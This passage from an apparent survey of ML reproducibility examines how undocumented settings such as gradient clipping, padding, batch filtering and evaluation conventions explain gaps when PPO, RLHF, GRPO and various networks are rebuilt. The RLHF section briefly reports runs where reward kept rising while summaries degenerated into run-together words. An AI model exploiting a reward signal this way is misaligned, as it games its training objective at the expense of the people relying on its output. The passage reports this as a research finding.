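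Standard PPO earns 501 more reward than plain TRPO on Walker2d, but this difference combines the effect of the new algorithm with that of the extras. Switching to PPO first lowers the reward by 56, and adding the extras then raises it by 557. Adding the extras to TRPO first raises the reward by 259, and switching to PPO then adds 242. Averaged over the two orders, the extras account for 81% of the gain on Walker2d, 84% on Hopper and 131% on Humanoid, where TRPO with extras beats PPO.

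The comparison somewhat favors TRPO with extras. Engstrom and colleagues searched for TRPO's best combination of extras and gave it one that PPO doesn't have, a limit on policy change that varies during training. PPO kept the extras from the released code. Comparing PPO only with its own stripped-down version avoids this problem, and the extras then account for 60% of the gain on Humanoid, 79% on Hopper and all of it on Walker2d.

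Ratio clipping, PPO's main idea, mattered less than the extras. On all three robots, PPO with tuned extras and no ratio clipping beat PPO with ratio clipping and no extras. Engstrom and colleagues explain that the new policy equals the old one at the start of every update, so $\rho$ is 1 and the cap has no effect. The size of the first step therefore depends on the optimizer, and in their measurements the largest ratios regularly exceeded the cap.

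The study didn't test gradient-norm clipping on its own. Its final settings list a clipping value of −1 for PPO both with and without the extras, which appears to mean that clipping was off in both. If so, clipping did not contribute to the gains that the extras brought to PPO.

### Clipping in 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested gradient-norm clipping in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*. They made more than 50 such choices configurable in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. With every option set as in OpenAI's code, its agents performed about as well as the PPO paper reported.

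For clipping, they tested no limit and thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. They drew 2,000 random configurations for each robot, also varying the learning rate and several kinds of normalization, and trained each with three seeds, for a total of 30,000 agents in this group of experiments. Clipping improved performance slightly and the threshold made little difference, so they rate clipping as "of secondary importance". Reimers and Gurevych had found much the same in sequence tagging.

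The study's scoring may understate the benefit of clipping. It uses the median of three seeds, which ignores a single failed run, and compares options by the 95th percentile across configurations, which is roughly the best of 20 tuning attempts. This measures what clipping adds to a well-tuned agent, but clipping may mainly prevent bad runs, as theory predicts for heavy-tailed noise. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues found such noise in PPO and likened gradient clipping to statistical techniques for data with many outliers. Someone who trains a rebuilt agent once, with settings not tuned for it, probably has more to gain from clipping than these scores indicate.

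Both studies found that details outside the papers matter a great deal. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that shrinking the initial weights in the policy's last layer, a choice they note publications rarely mention, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. They also found that OpenAI's undocumented value clipping made results worse at every threshold. OpenAI's code splits the recorded experience into single steps and shuffles them into small batches, which the PPO paper doesn't mention. In their tests, shuffling this way worked best when the program also recalculated the advantages before each pass over the data.

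The studies differ more on the algorithm. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that PPO's objective beat five alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. The two alternatives that don't limit how much the policy changes did worst. These results don't contradict the finding that PPO and TRPO perform similarly with the same extras, because TRPO wasn't one of the alternatives.

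The studies also disagree about lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues needed it to reach the highest rewards, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues saw only very small gains except on one robot, where it added 15%. This may be because Engstrom and colleagues recorded the final reward, while Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged the reward over the whole run, which gives little weight to improvements near the end. The two teams also got opposite results on Walker2d from normalizing the value network's targets. Andrychowicz and colleagues think this could be because they had turned value clipping off, in which case the effect of one undocumented setting depended on another.

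*The Successful Ingredients of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, a third study that compares methods within one program, partly supports both views. Its experiments show that recent algorithms bring real advances, but also that a few simple ingredients can be enough for top performance.

### Which version of the code

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang et al., ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traces how the official PPO code changed. On the Atari game Breakout, the version used for the 2017 PPO paper scored 274.8, a 2018 rewrite scored 114.3, and the last version, from January 2020, scored 409.3. The scores come from separate benchmarks, so some of the difference may be due to how each was run. Two libraries that copied the last version closely score about 400, while one that didn't scores 201 after 2.5 times as much training.

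According to the ICLR Blog Track post, Engstrom and colleagues studied the last version of the PPO code, so some of the nine extras may not have been in the code that produced the 2017 paper's scores. Their experiment shows what the extras did in PPO as most people now use it, but it doesn't necessarily explain the published gain.

Huang and colleagues list 37 implementation details of PPO, 13 of which apply to every task. These include gradient-norm clipping at 0.5 and Adam's constant $\varepsilon$, which the code sets to 0.00001. The PPO paper doesn't give this value of $\varepsilon$, the code doesn't offer it as an option, and PyTorch's default is a thousand times smaller. For a parameter whose gradient stays near 0.00001, the larger constant halves the step, while PyTorch's default barely changes it. Yet Andrychowicz and colleagues found no difference in score between values from 0.000000001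 to 0.0001 on their robot control tasks.

Huang and colleagues reimplemented PPO with these details and closely matched the original results in several kinds of task. To do so, they copied at least one choice they considered wrong, the way the program treats a game that it stops at a time limit. Correcting it might have moved their results further from the reported ones.

### Padding and end-of-text tokens in human feedback training

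Language-model developers adopted PPO to train models from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. PPO then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the PPO algorithm in 2020 to train models that summarize Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole process with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and listed 25 implementation details. Several concern padding and the end-of-text token, which a model produces to end its answer.

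Many programs also use the end-of-text token as padding. The mask that excludes padding from the loss then also excludes the token that marks the end of each summary, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token and report that their models always learned to end summaries.

The reward model also needs the end-of-text token, because it learns to score a summary only at that position. Its values elsewhere are meaningless. In one example, they run from about −7 to 0.24, while the valid score at the end is 0.65. A summary with no end-of-text token within its 53-token limit has no valid score, so the program gives it a fixed reward of −1, which also teaches the summarizing model to finish in time. Huang and colleagues had to infer this rule. They noticed that OpenAI's released model always finished within the limit, and they suspect that OpenAI used a rule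 described in related work.

They also padded complete texts on the right for training. When generating a summary, the model continues from the last position, so the padding has to go before the prompt. With the correct masks, switching sides changed the largest model's average reward by only 0.0005.

Huang and colleagues report a mismatch between OpenAI's paper and code. In the paper, the reward model's initial output weights come from a normal distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0,\,1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the model. The code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, and Huang and colleagues call the paper's version a typo. It may only be a difference in notation, because a variance of $1/(d+1)$ is a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. But if a reader took the paper's value as a standard deviation, a model of width 1,024 would start with weights about 32 times too small.

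Huang and colleagues' two larger models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. This confirms that the full list of details is enough, but it doesn't show which ones are necessary, because the researchers report switching only reward whitening on and off. Reward whitening rescales the rewards in each batch. Models trained with it wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred less often. The difference in preference nearly disappeared when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. The choice of seed had a larger effect on the smallest model. In two of its runs, the reward kept rising while the summaries degenerated, in some cases into words run together without spaces. The judge preferred the summaries from these runs to human ones less than 20% of the time.

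Even this careful account omits gradient-norm clipping from its hyperparameter tables, so a reader has to check the released code to learn whether the program used it.

### Reasoning models with missing recipes

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a report on its training. OpenAI had disclosed less about its reasoning models, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, full technical details of o1 and o3 were still proprietary in June 2026.

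DeepSeek trained R1 with a variant of PPO called GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so it needs no value network.

*DAPO* (2025), from the company ByteDance and three academic partners, started with standard GRPO and an open model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, using its method on a model of the same family and size. The DAPO team got 30%. They suspected that the R1 report had left out critical details, and closed the gap with five changes, one after another:

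| Change | Score after the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper cap on $\rho$ from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 | 2 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 42 | 1 |
| Drop questions that give no signal | 50 | 8 |

By default, the program marked every answer that hit the length limit as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. The team first left those answers out of the loss, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens gets −0.5. Raising the cap on $\rho$ helps the model try unlikely words. With a cap of 1.2, a word that starts at a probability of 0.01 gets no further push once it reaches 0.012. Averaging the loss over all tokens stops tokens in long answers from counting less, a problem that averaging faults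 also cause in supervised training. Here it raised the score by only one point.

The largest gain came from batch composition. If all 16 sampled answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the gradient. If the model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent attempts, all 16 answers will be right for 19% of the questions. At a success rate of 98%, that rises to 72%, and only about 140 questions in a batch of 512 would contribute to the gradient. The DAPO program keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. A reader who copied the batch size from a paper without knowing about such a filter would train on effectively smaller batches as the model improved.

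The DAPO results don't show what DeepSeek did. The DAPO team passed DeepSeek's score in half the training steps, with its own dataset and techniques it presents as new, so the original 17-point gap may have had other causes. The gains also depend on the order of the changes, and the table gives one score per stage, with no measure of variation across training seeds. The competition has 30 problems, so the 1-point gain is about a third of a problem.

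Hugging Face's *Open-R1* set out to rebuild the training pipeline and data that DeepSeek hadn't published for R1. It began by rerunning the evaluation, testing six smaller models that DeepSeek had released on 500 mathematics problems with DeepSeek's parameters. The scores ranged from 3.3 points below DeepSeek's reported figures to 0.7 above. Hugging Face counted this as a successful reproduction, but a gap of 3.3 points is larger than three of the five gains in the DAPO table, and no training setting could have caused it because the models were already trained.

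Those smaller models were trained with supervised learning on answers that R1 generated, and this part was easier to reproduce. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the project's code page, reports that models trained on its own dataset match DeepSeek's. The result doesn't extend to the reinforcement-learning stage that produced R1.

By 2026, researchers were also studying variation that no list of hyperparameters would capture. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) repeatedly trained small models with GRPO on tasks with checkable answers, such as building an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The experiments varied the seed, low-level execution settings or the randomness in later sampled answers, and found that how often a model admitted a failed attempt was unstable. Two people could therefore follow the same recipe and get models that match on accuracy but differ in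 how often they admit failure.

### How far this carries over to supervised training

The PPO experiments show that undocumented settings can produce most of a gain that people credit to an algorithm. Melis and colleagues also found this problem in supervised language models.

The size of the effect probably carries over less well to supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so a bad update leads to worse data and then to more bad updates, whereas in supervised training a bad update doesn't change the next batch. PPO's extras raised its reward by 17 to 20%, while leaving out gradient-norm clipping typically lowered the supervised taggers' accuracy or F1 by less than one point. This comparison is rough because the units differ and PPO had several extras rather than one.

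Some of the details apply unchanged to supervised training. When the padding mask hides the end-of-text token, the harm occurs during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning starts. The two bugs that Limozin and colleagues fixed in supervised fine-tuning had lowered scores by about as many points as the DAPO team gained by ignoring cut-off answers.

Gradient-norm clipping typically brings only a small gain in both fields. If a reimplementation falls far short of the reported accuracy, several missing settings or a bug are therefore more likely causes than the clipping threshold, unless training has visibly collapsed.

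## Reports from people who rebuilt a published model

Unlike experimenters, who choose which setting to change, people who rebuild a published model don't know in advance which settings matter. They usually learn that something is missing when their score comes out too low. Some have written up what was missing, how they found it and what each repair did to the score.

### Five scores for one language-inference model

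The Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Its reported accuracy is 88.0% on the test set of a Stanford collection of sentence pairs. *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* describes how three researchers in Yerevan rebuilt it for a reproducibility challenge at ICLR 2018. They wrote the network from scratch in Keras because they didn't know that the original authors had released their TensorFlow code.

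The paper didn't give the rule for drawing the initial parameters, the maximum length of a word, or the sizes of the part of the network that reads individual characters. The team asked the authors and meanwhile tried random values. The best combination used 55 numbers to represent each character and 77 filters (small pattern detectors). The authors then replied that they had used 8 and 100, but those values gave lower accuracy.

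| Version | Test accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Best random guesses for the missing sizes | 84.48 | |
| The authors' actual values | 82.21 | −2.27 |
| Learning rate, weight penalty and dense blocks corrected | 86.38 | +4.17 |
| Two more dropout layers | 86.31 | −0.07 |
| New optimizer schedule | 87.27 | +0.96 |
| Reported accuracy | 88.0 | |

The correct values lowered the score because the rest of the network was still wrong. The team was training with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5 and a penalty on large weights that was ten times too weak. They had also built two transition blocks instead of the original's three. Their random search had found sizes that suited this faulty network, so the true sizes would not necessarily do better in it. Someone who kept only the changes that raised the score would have rejected the correct values and moved further from the original.

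The team found the remaining errors after noticing that their network had a very different number of parameters from the original. They read the released code and found six differences in the dense blocks, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. A missing transition block explained most of the gap in the parameter count. The team had misread one sentence of the paper. The paper also said that an activation function followed every convolution unless otherwise noted, but the code omitted it from the transition layers.

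They corrected these six differences and two mistakes of their own in a single run, which gained 4.17 points. The learning rate could account for much of that, since it had been five times too low. The largest gain in the table therefore reflects both omissions in the paper and misreadings and mistakes by the people rebuilding the model.

The team found three more differences as they read further in the code. It had dropout layers that the paper didn't mention. The paper described a switch from the Adadelta optimizer to SGD when progress stopped, but those lines were commented out in the released code. The team kept the switch to stay consistent with the paper. The original program scored the model on development data every 1,000 updates, and more often as the score rose, while the team scored it once per epoch, or every 7,849 updates.

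The best run used Adam, then Adadelta, then SGD, and checked the model every 500 updates. Over 47 epochs, this gave about 740 checkpoints instead of one per epoch, so some of the last 0.96 points may come from picking the best of a larger set. The team attributes the shortfall mainly to the optimizer and the choice of checkpoint, but it changed both at once.

They also reran the original code, which reached 88.28% on the development data. They couldn't get a test score because the program hadn't saved its checkpoints, but development and test accuracy never differed by more than about half a point in their experiments. The original code therefore probably reaches the reported accuracy, and the last 0.73 points come from luck or from a difference the team didn't find. Their list of fourteen missing details, differences and mistakes doesn't include clipping or how sentences were batched. Either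 setting could still account for part of the remaining gap, because the list covers only what the team noticed.

### Four conventions outside the configuration files

LeWorldModel learns to predict how a scene will change after an action, and a planner uses its predictions to choose actions. In its simplest test, TwoRoom, an agent must reach a goal somewhere in two rooms joined by a door. The model's designers reported that the agent reached about 87% of the goals. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) describes rebuilding the model on rented processors for about six dollars per training run.

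Singh worked from the paper and the released code but wrote the training program anew. Three of the four runs appeared not to converge. Singh had twice compared the settings with the released configuration files and concluded both times that they matched. Those files listed clipping at 1.0, which Singh's program also used. A third audit compared 40 elements with the source code itself, and found four conventions that a reader of the configuration files would miss:

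- The model moves forward five frames at a time. The original passes it all five actions taken in between, while Singh's program passed only one.
- Each action has two numbers, so the part of the network that reads actions needs ten inputs. The training script sets this width when it runs. Singh had used two.
- The original rescales pixel values by the average and spread of ImageNet, a large public image collection. Singh had only divided them by 255.
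- The original rescales each action by its average and spread over the dataset. Singh had used raw actions.

The configuration saved with the released model records the width of ten, but a reader would still have to work out what the ten numbers are.

Singh calculated the error caused by the missing actions. In TwoRoom, the agent's movement equals a fixed speed times the sum of its actions. The program supplied only one action, and the position calculated from it was off by a median of 25.59 units, while a typical move covered 13.3. The network's input therefore lacked the information needed to predict most of its target, however long it trained.

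Two of the four runs differed only in these conventions. Without them, the training loss reached about 0.30 in the first epoch and stayed there for the other nine. With them, it fell in every epoch, down to 0.0146. The held-out loss was 0.3064 without the conventions and 0.0086 with them, a factor of 36. Both runs clipped gradient norms at 1.0, as the original did, but this did not fix the run with the wrong inputs.

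Singh corrected all four conventions together, so the evidence on each one alone is weaker. The designers' released model made prediction errors twelve times as large when Singh gave it pixels without the ImageNet rescaling, and the corrected model's error roughly tripled with raw actions. Both tests show that a trained model needs the kind of input it learned from, but not that a model trained on the other kind from the start would have failed to converge.

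As with DIIN, correcting the details at first seemed to make the model worse. Singh logged a validation loss of 1.46 for the uncorrected model and 4.60 for the corrected one. The cause was batch normalization, which during evaluation uses averages and spreads stored during training. One stored spread was so small that dividing by it magnified any error from outdated stored values at least 72 times. After Singh recomputed these values from a few hundred training batches, without changing any weights, the loss fell to 0.31 for the uncorrected model and 0.0086 for the corrected one. One of the corrections also exposed a problem in the data, where each of the 10,000 recorded episodes ends with an undefined action. Singh's first program read every fifth action and happened to skip the undefined ones, but the corrected program read every action and would have crashed on them.

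The effect on the final score is much less certain than the effect on the loss. The corrected model reached 47 of 50 goals (94.0%), and the designers' released model reached 42 of the same 50 (84.0%) in Singh's program. A gap of five goals is too small to establish a difference, and Singh trained each version with a single seed. An earlier model without the corrections, which also differed in learning rate and several other ways, reached 39 goals (78.0%).

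Singh's test settings mattered far more. The paper's appendix places the goal 100 frames ahead and allows 150 steps, while the released configuration places it 25 frames ahead and allows 50. The designers' model reached 84.0% of goals with the released settings and 14.0% with those in the appendix, so someone who followed the paper would have looked for a training fault that didn't exist.

Singh found the four conventions by rewriting the training program, and notes that "a rerun would have inherited them silently". But Singh did not rerun the script, so it is unknown whether it reaches the reported accuracy in the paper's ten epochs or needs the hundred in the configuration file. Singh also could not recover the learning-rate schedule behind the released model, and had received no reply from the designers. The DIIN team did both a rerun and a reimplementation, and needed both to learn that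 the fault was in their own version.

### Text models that may have lacked clipping

Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, come closest to naming clipping as the cause of a shortfall. Recurrent networks that read long texts usually train on short pieces, and the gradient calculation stops at the start of each piece. The gradient is wrong on average because it ignores the influence of earlier text. Tallec and Ollivier proposed cutting the text at random places and reweighting the calculation to remove this bias.

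They compared their method with the standard one by training an LSTM to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Scores are in bits per character, the average information still needed to identify the next character given the model's prediction, so lower is better. The standard method scored 1.43 and theirs 1.40. Published scores for similar LSTMs ranged from 1.26 to 1.38, although the 1.26 came from a different split of the text into training and test sets.

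Tallec and Ollivier suggest that the gap may come from leaving out gradient clipping and the shuffling of text pieces. They left out both deliberately because they were testing a gradient that is right on average, and either technique would have spoiled that property. The example with nine small gradients and one large one showed how clipping does so. They didn't run a version with clipping or shuffling, so the explanation remains a guess. It is also doubtful in theory, because they trained with Adam, which already limits much of what clipping would do.

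A rebuilt model on the same text shows that other differences could easily produce the 0.05 gap to the nearest comparable score. In *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* (2018), Kádár, Côté and colleagues rebuilt a recurrent network that learns to divide text into segments such as words while it predicts characters. Chung and colleagues, who designed the network, had reported 1.25 bits per character. They shared their code on request, but it lacked layer normalization (a rescaling of the values inside each layer), the learning-rate schedule and the evaluation procedure. It also contained a weight penalty and a special way of initializing the parameters, and their paper gave no details of either.

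Kádár and colleagues filled the gaps and then tested the parts one by one. They limited the gradient norm to 1.0 in every run.

| Version | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues' network, as reported | 1.25 |
| Rebuilt, without schedule or layer normalization | 1.39 |
| With schedule | 1.32 |
| With schedule and layer normalization | 1.27 |
| The same, with the paper's rule for the top layer | 1.29 |
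| With schedule, layer normalization and a simpler output layer | 1.25 |
| Ordinary three-layer LSTM, as reported | 1.29 |
| Ordinary LSTM with schedule and layer normalization | 1.32 |
| The same, with the simpler output layer | 1.26 |

The learning-rate schedule alone improved the score by 0.07, more than the 0.05 gap that Tallec and Ollivier tried to explain. They don't mention using a schedule, so the gap could have come from the learning rate as easily as from clipping.

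Kádár and colleagues would have fallen well short of the reported accuracy if they had only rerun the shared code, so having the code doesn't guarantee having all the settings. Following the paper more closely didn't always help either. The paper and the code differed on when the top layer should leave its state unchanged, and the paper's rule gave a slightly worse score. The model's designers had also described gradually raising the steepness of the function that determines where a segment ends, from 0.5 to as much as 2.5. When Kádár and colleagues fixed it at 1.0, training broke down after 4,000 updates and the score was 4.32, even though they were clipping the gradient norm.

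On a larger text collection, Text8, the rebuilt network scored 1.36 against a reported 1.29, where lower is better. The ordinary LSTM scored 1.37, slightly better than the reported 1.39, so the new design's advantage shrank from 0.10 to 0.01. Kádár and colleagues think the shared script may have suited only the smaller collection, and that the original might have used different initialization or layer normalization on Text8. They did not investigate further. Melis and colleagues had likewise found that newer designs lost their lead once the LSTMs were tuned.

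### A port that needed clipping, and a threshold that behaved differently

*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) compares four models that answer a question about a picture and then justify the answer in a sentence. To include one of them, PJ-X, Kayser and colleagues translated its code from Caffe, an older library, to PyTorch. The translated model didn't train properly because a normalization step reduced the gradients of earlier parts of the network to zero, and other gradients were too large. They fixed this by replacing the normalization with layer normalization and clipping gradients at 0.1.

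Their version of PJ-X then came close to the original. It scored 20.1 on BLEU-4, a version of the BLEU score, compared with a reported 19.8, and 71.8 on CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human sentences, compared with 73.4. A second model, FME, had no public code, so they rebuilt it from its paper with advice from its first author, again with clipping at 0.1. It scored 20.8 on BLEU-4, compared with a reported 23.5. They had left out a rule for filtering the training data because they couldn't reconstruct it from the description.

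Kayser and colleagues give no scores for either model without clipping, so the size of its effect is unknown. For PJ-X, they also introduced it together with another change. They don't say whether 0.1 limited the gradient norm or individual values. Their fix doesn't show that the PJ-X designers had used clipping without reporting it, because Kayser and colleagues had the designers' code and describe clipping as an addition. The model may have needed clipping only in the new software.

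Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* rebuilt Menon and colleagues' study of whether clipping helps when some training labels are wrong. In the main experiments, a network learns to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection after the experimenters replace a share of the labels at random. The original and the reimplementation both used a gradient-norm limit of 0.1.

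Several settings in the paper were wrong or missing. It gave a weight decay (the penalty on large weights) of 0.005, but the experiments had used 0.0005. It also omitted the optimizer's use of Nesterov momentum, a variant that carries part of each step over into the next. In smaller experiments on artificial data, two thresholds were wrong, which Mizrahi and colleagues noticed because one of them would have had no effect. The authors answered the group's questions promptly and in detail, but could not say exactly which layers they had removed from ResNet-50, a standard image network, to adapt it to small pictures.

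With the corrected settings, most scores were higher than the originals, and the effect of clipping changed. The table gives accuracy in percent on test images with correct labels.

| Share of wrong training labels | Original, no clipping | Original, clipping | Rebuilt, no clipping | Rebuilt, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| 20% | 72.4 | 68.7 | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| 40% | 61.4 | 56.7 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
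| 60% | 40.6 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 67.6 |

With 40% wrong labels, clipping lowered the original network's score by 4.7 points and raised the rebuilt one's by 10.9. With 60%, it raised the original's score by 3.6 points and the rebuilt one's by 23.6. Mizrahi and colleagues trained each version three times, and the scores varied between runs by far less than these differences. For some of the other methods, they changed the random choice of wrong labels, which made little difference. They suspect the discrepancy comes from the network's unknown layers, and mention that the original implementation used TensorFlow while theirs used PyTorch.

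The choice of software could matter because of how it handles weight decay, although Mizrahi and colleagues didn't test this. PyTorch's standard SGD adds weight decay after the program has clipped the gradient, whereas TensorFlow programs often include the penalty in the loss, so clipping acts on it too. If the network's weights have a total norm of 100, a decay of 0.0005 adds a vector of length 0.05, half the clipping limit. With the misprinted value of 0.005, its length would be 0.5, five times the limit, and the penalty would overwhelm what the network learns from the images.

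On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, clipping at the same threshold of 0.1 lowered the rebuilt network's accuracy with correct labels from 75.4% to 23.5%. The original network showed the same pattern, falling from 66.6% to 28.8%. By contrast, Reimers and Gurevych found that thresholds between 1 and 10 gave nearly the same results for their sequence taggers. Guessing a missing threshold would usually do little harm within that common range, but could greatly reduce accuracy outside it.

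None of these teams tested clipping and batching by length together, and none compared a rebuilt text model with and without either one. The closest example of an isolated fix to a batching fault is Limozin and colleagues' correction of an averaging error in fine-tuning software, and the gain from it was within the variation between seeds.

### When the data explains the gap

A winning system in a 2018 contest on scientific abstracts identified relations between technical terms, such as one method being part of another. Building it involved many choices before training. Rim, Tu and colleagues (2020) rebuilt it without the original code in *Reproducing Neural Ensemble Classifier for Semantic Relation Extraction in Scientific Papers*, for a task that tested whether published results could be reproduced.

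| Part of the contest | Reported F1 | Rebuilt F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classify relations, terms marked by hand | 81.7 | 80.67 |
| Classify relations, terms marked automatically | 90.4 | 83.81 |
| Find related pairs of terms | 48.8 | 39.74 |
| Find pairs and classify them | 49.3 | 43.13 |

The original system learned its word representations from a collection of language-processing papers and from abstracts posted online. The paper didn't specify which version of the collection was used, so Rim and colleagues counted the words in each and took the version closest to the published total of 90 million. When they downloaded the abstracts as described, they got about twice the published number of words because many more abstracts had been posted since, so they chose an earlier cutoff date.

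The artificial training sentences were harder to match. The original team had generated sentences, scored them with a language model and kept those above a stated threshold, which left 61. The same threshold left Rim and colleagues with about 33,000, so they kept the 61 best instead. They also deliberately skipped the paper's final step, which allowed each term only one relation, because they could find no justification for it. Any of these choices could have lowered their model's score. Rim and colleagues think the outside text and the artificial sentences explain most of the gap.

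Two of their observations do concern training. The paper didn't state the padded sentence length, so Rim and colleagues padded to the longest sentence in the training data. Their LSTM masked the padding, so the exact length shouldn't have mattered for that network. Their networks also failed to converge at the published learning rate of 0.01, and trained only after they lowered it to 0.005 for one kind of network and 0.001 for the other. Clipping widens the range of usable learning rates, so this could have happened because the original training used clipping and theirs didn't. A different loss scale or framework default could also explain it, and Rim and colleagues don't report trying clipping, so the cause remains unknown.

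Sometimes the reported accuracy itself is in doubt. *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (Htut, Cho and Bowman, 2018) examined PRPN, a network that learns to predict words and also divides sentences into nested phrases without being shown any grammar. Its designers had reported the first strong result of this kind for a neural network. Htut and colleagues reran the published code and noticed that the designers had trained the network on the test sentences, though not on their grammatical labels, and had used those labels to tune it.

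Htut and colleagues retrained the network on properly separated data, with five seeds for each version. They scored each version by F1, which here measures how well the network's phrases match those marked by linguists. On the test section, the version tuned for grammar averaged 26.4 when its training data included the test sentences and 26.2 when it didn't, so the leak had made almost no difference. The version that the designers had tuned only to predict words scored 37.4, and random phrase structures scored 21.3. The main claim held up, although the experiment behind it was unsound.

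Most people who rebuilt PRPN would have separated the data as a matter of course. If their score had then come out lower, they could not have told whether the cause was the separation, a missing setting or their own code. Htut and colleagues could identify the cause because they kept the code fixed and changed only the data. Evaluation can mislead in the same way. Kádár and colleagues cite a replication of nine programs that analyze the structure of whole documents, which found that most of the recent progress came from differences in how researchers had scored the programs.

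### What a case report cannot show

The most common weakness in these reports is that the rebuilders changed several things between one score and the next. This was reasonable, since they wanted a working model and each run took time or money. Separating the effects would have been expensive for DIIN, where fourteen items that can each be right or wrong make 16,384 combinations. It would have been cheap for LeWorldModel. The width of the action input follows from the number of actions supplied, so only three conventions can vary independently, which makes eight versions at about six dollars each. Singh had already trained two of them, and the other six would have cost about $36, compared with the $24 that Singh spent in total. Ranking the conventions by their effect on the score would still have required training each version with several seeds.

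The order of the repairs also affects how much credit each one gets. The last one made before the scores agree looks like the cause. The two extra dropout layers in DIIN seemed useless when the team added them to a network with the wrong optimizer schedule, and nobody knows whether they would have helped after the schedule changed.

Rebuilders also tend to stop when their score matches the published one, but a match can come from the wrong change. Kádár and colleagues reached exactly the reported 1.25 bits per character with a simpler output layer than the original designers had used. If they had looked only at the score, they might have concluded that the reimplementation was complete, even though the simpler layer could have been making up for a missing undocumented setting.

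A setting that a report doesn't mention may have been present, absent or never checked. This is a particular problem for clipping and batching by length, because neither changes the network's structure. The DIIN team discovered a missing block because the parameter counts disagreed, but comparing parameter counts would not have revealed a missing clipping threshold or sorting step.

These reports are also an unusual sample. Three of them, on DIIN, label noise and relation extraction, came from a reproducibility challenge or a contest that asked for write-ups whatever the outcome. Tallec and Ollivier mention their shortfall in one paragraph of a paper about something else, and Kayser and colleagues put theirs in an appendix. In several cases the original authors answered questions or shared code, which a typical rebuilder can't count on. People who match the reported accuracy at the first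 attempt, or who fail without finding out why, have little to publish. Someone who gave up on a model because its clipping threshold was missing would probably have switched to another model and left no record.

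## Counts over many papers: how often reimplementation succeeds

Counts over many papers can show how common failure is because the researcher chooses the papers first, then tries to reproduce each one's results and records every outcome. Success rates in such counts range from about 12% to 86%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers tried to repeat and how closely a result had to match the original.

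### One person and 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reports trying to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeding with 162 of them (63.5%). The papers date from 1984 to 2017. Raff made the attempts between 2012 and 2017, many of them for a software library. An attempt counted as a success if the new code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. Where a paper ranked its method against others, 90% of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

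Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested each one for a link with success. The table shows four of them.

| Feature of the paper | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters stated | 192 | 138 | 72% |
| Hyperparameters stated in part | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Hyperparameters not stated | 55 | 21 | 38% |
| Authors released code | 136 | 92 | 68% |
| Authors did not release code | 119 | 70 | 59% |
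| Authors answered questions | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Authors did not answer | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| One reading was enough to write the program | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| Six or more readings were needed | 75 | 14 | 19% |

The 34-point gap between papers that stated their hyperparameters and papers that didn't is far too large to be due to chance. Some of it may have another cause, because authors who list their hyperparameters probably describe the rest of their method well too, and Raff tested each feature separately, without controlling for the others.

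The hyperparameter rows also miss undocumented settings. Raff marked hyperparameters as stated if the paper gave the final values, or the range of values and the method for choosing among them. A paper that used gradient clipping without mentioning it would still count as stating its hyperparameters, because a reader wouldn't know the setting was missing. The 72% therefore probably includes papers with undocumented settings.

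Papers with released code had a success rate 9 points higher, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). With samples of this size, the true difference could be from 3 points in favor of papers without code to about 21 points in favor of papers with it. Because Raff never looked at the code, the comparison tests whether authors who release code also write papers that are easier to implement, not whether the code itself helps a reader.

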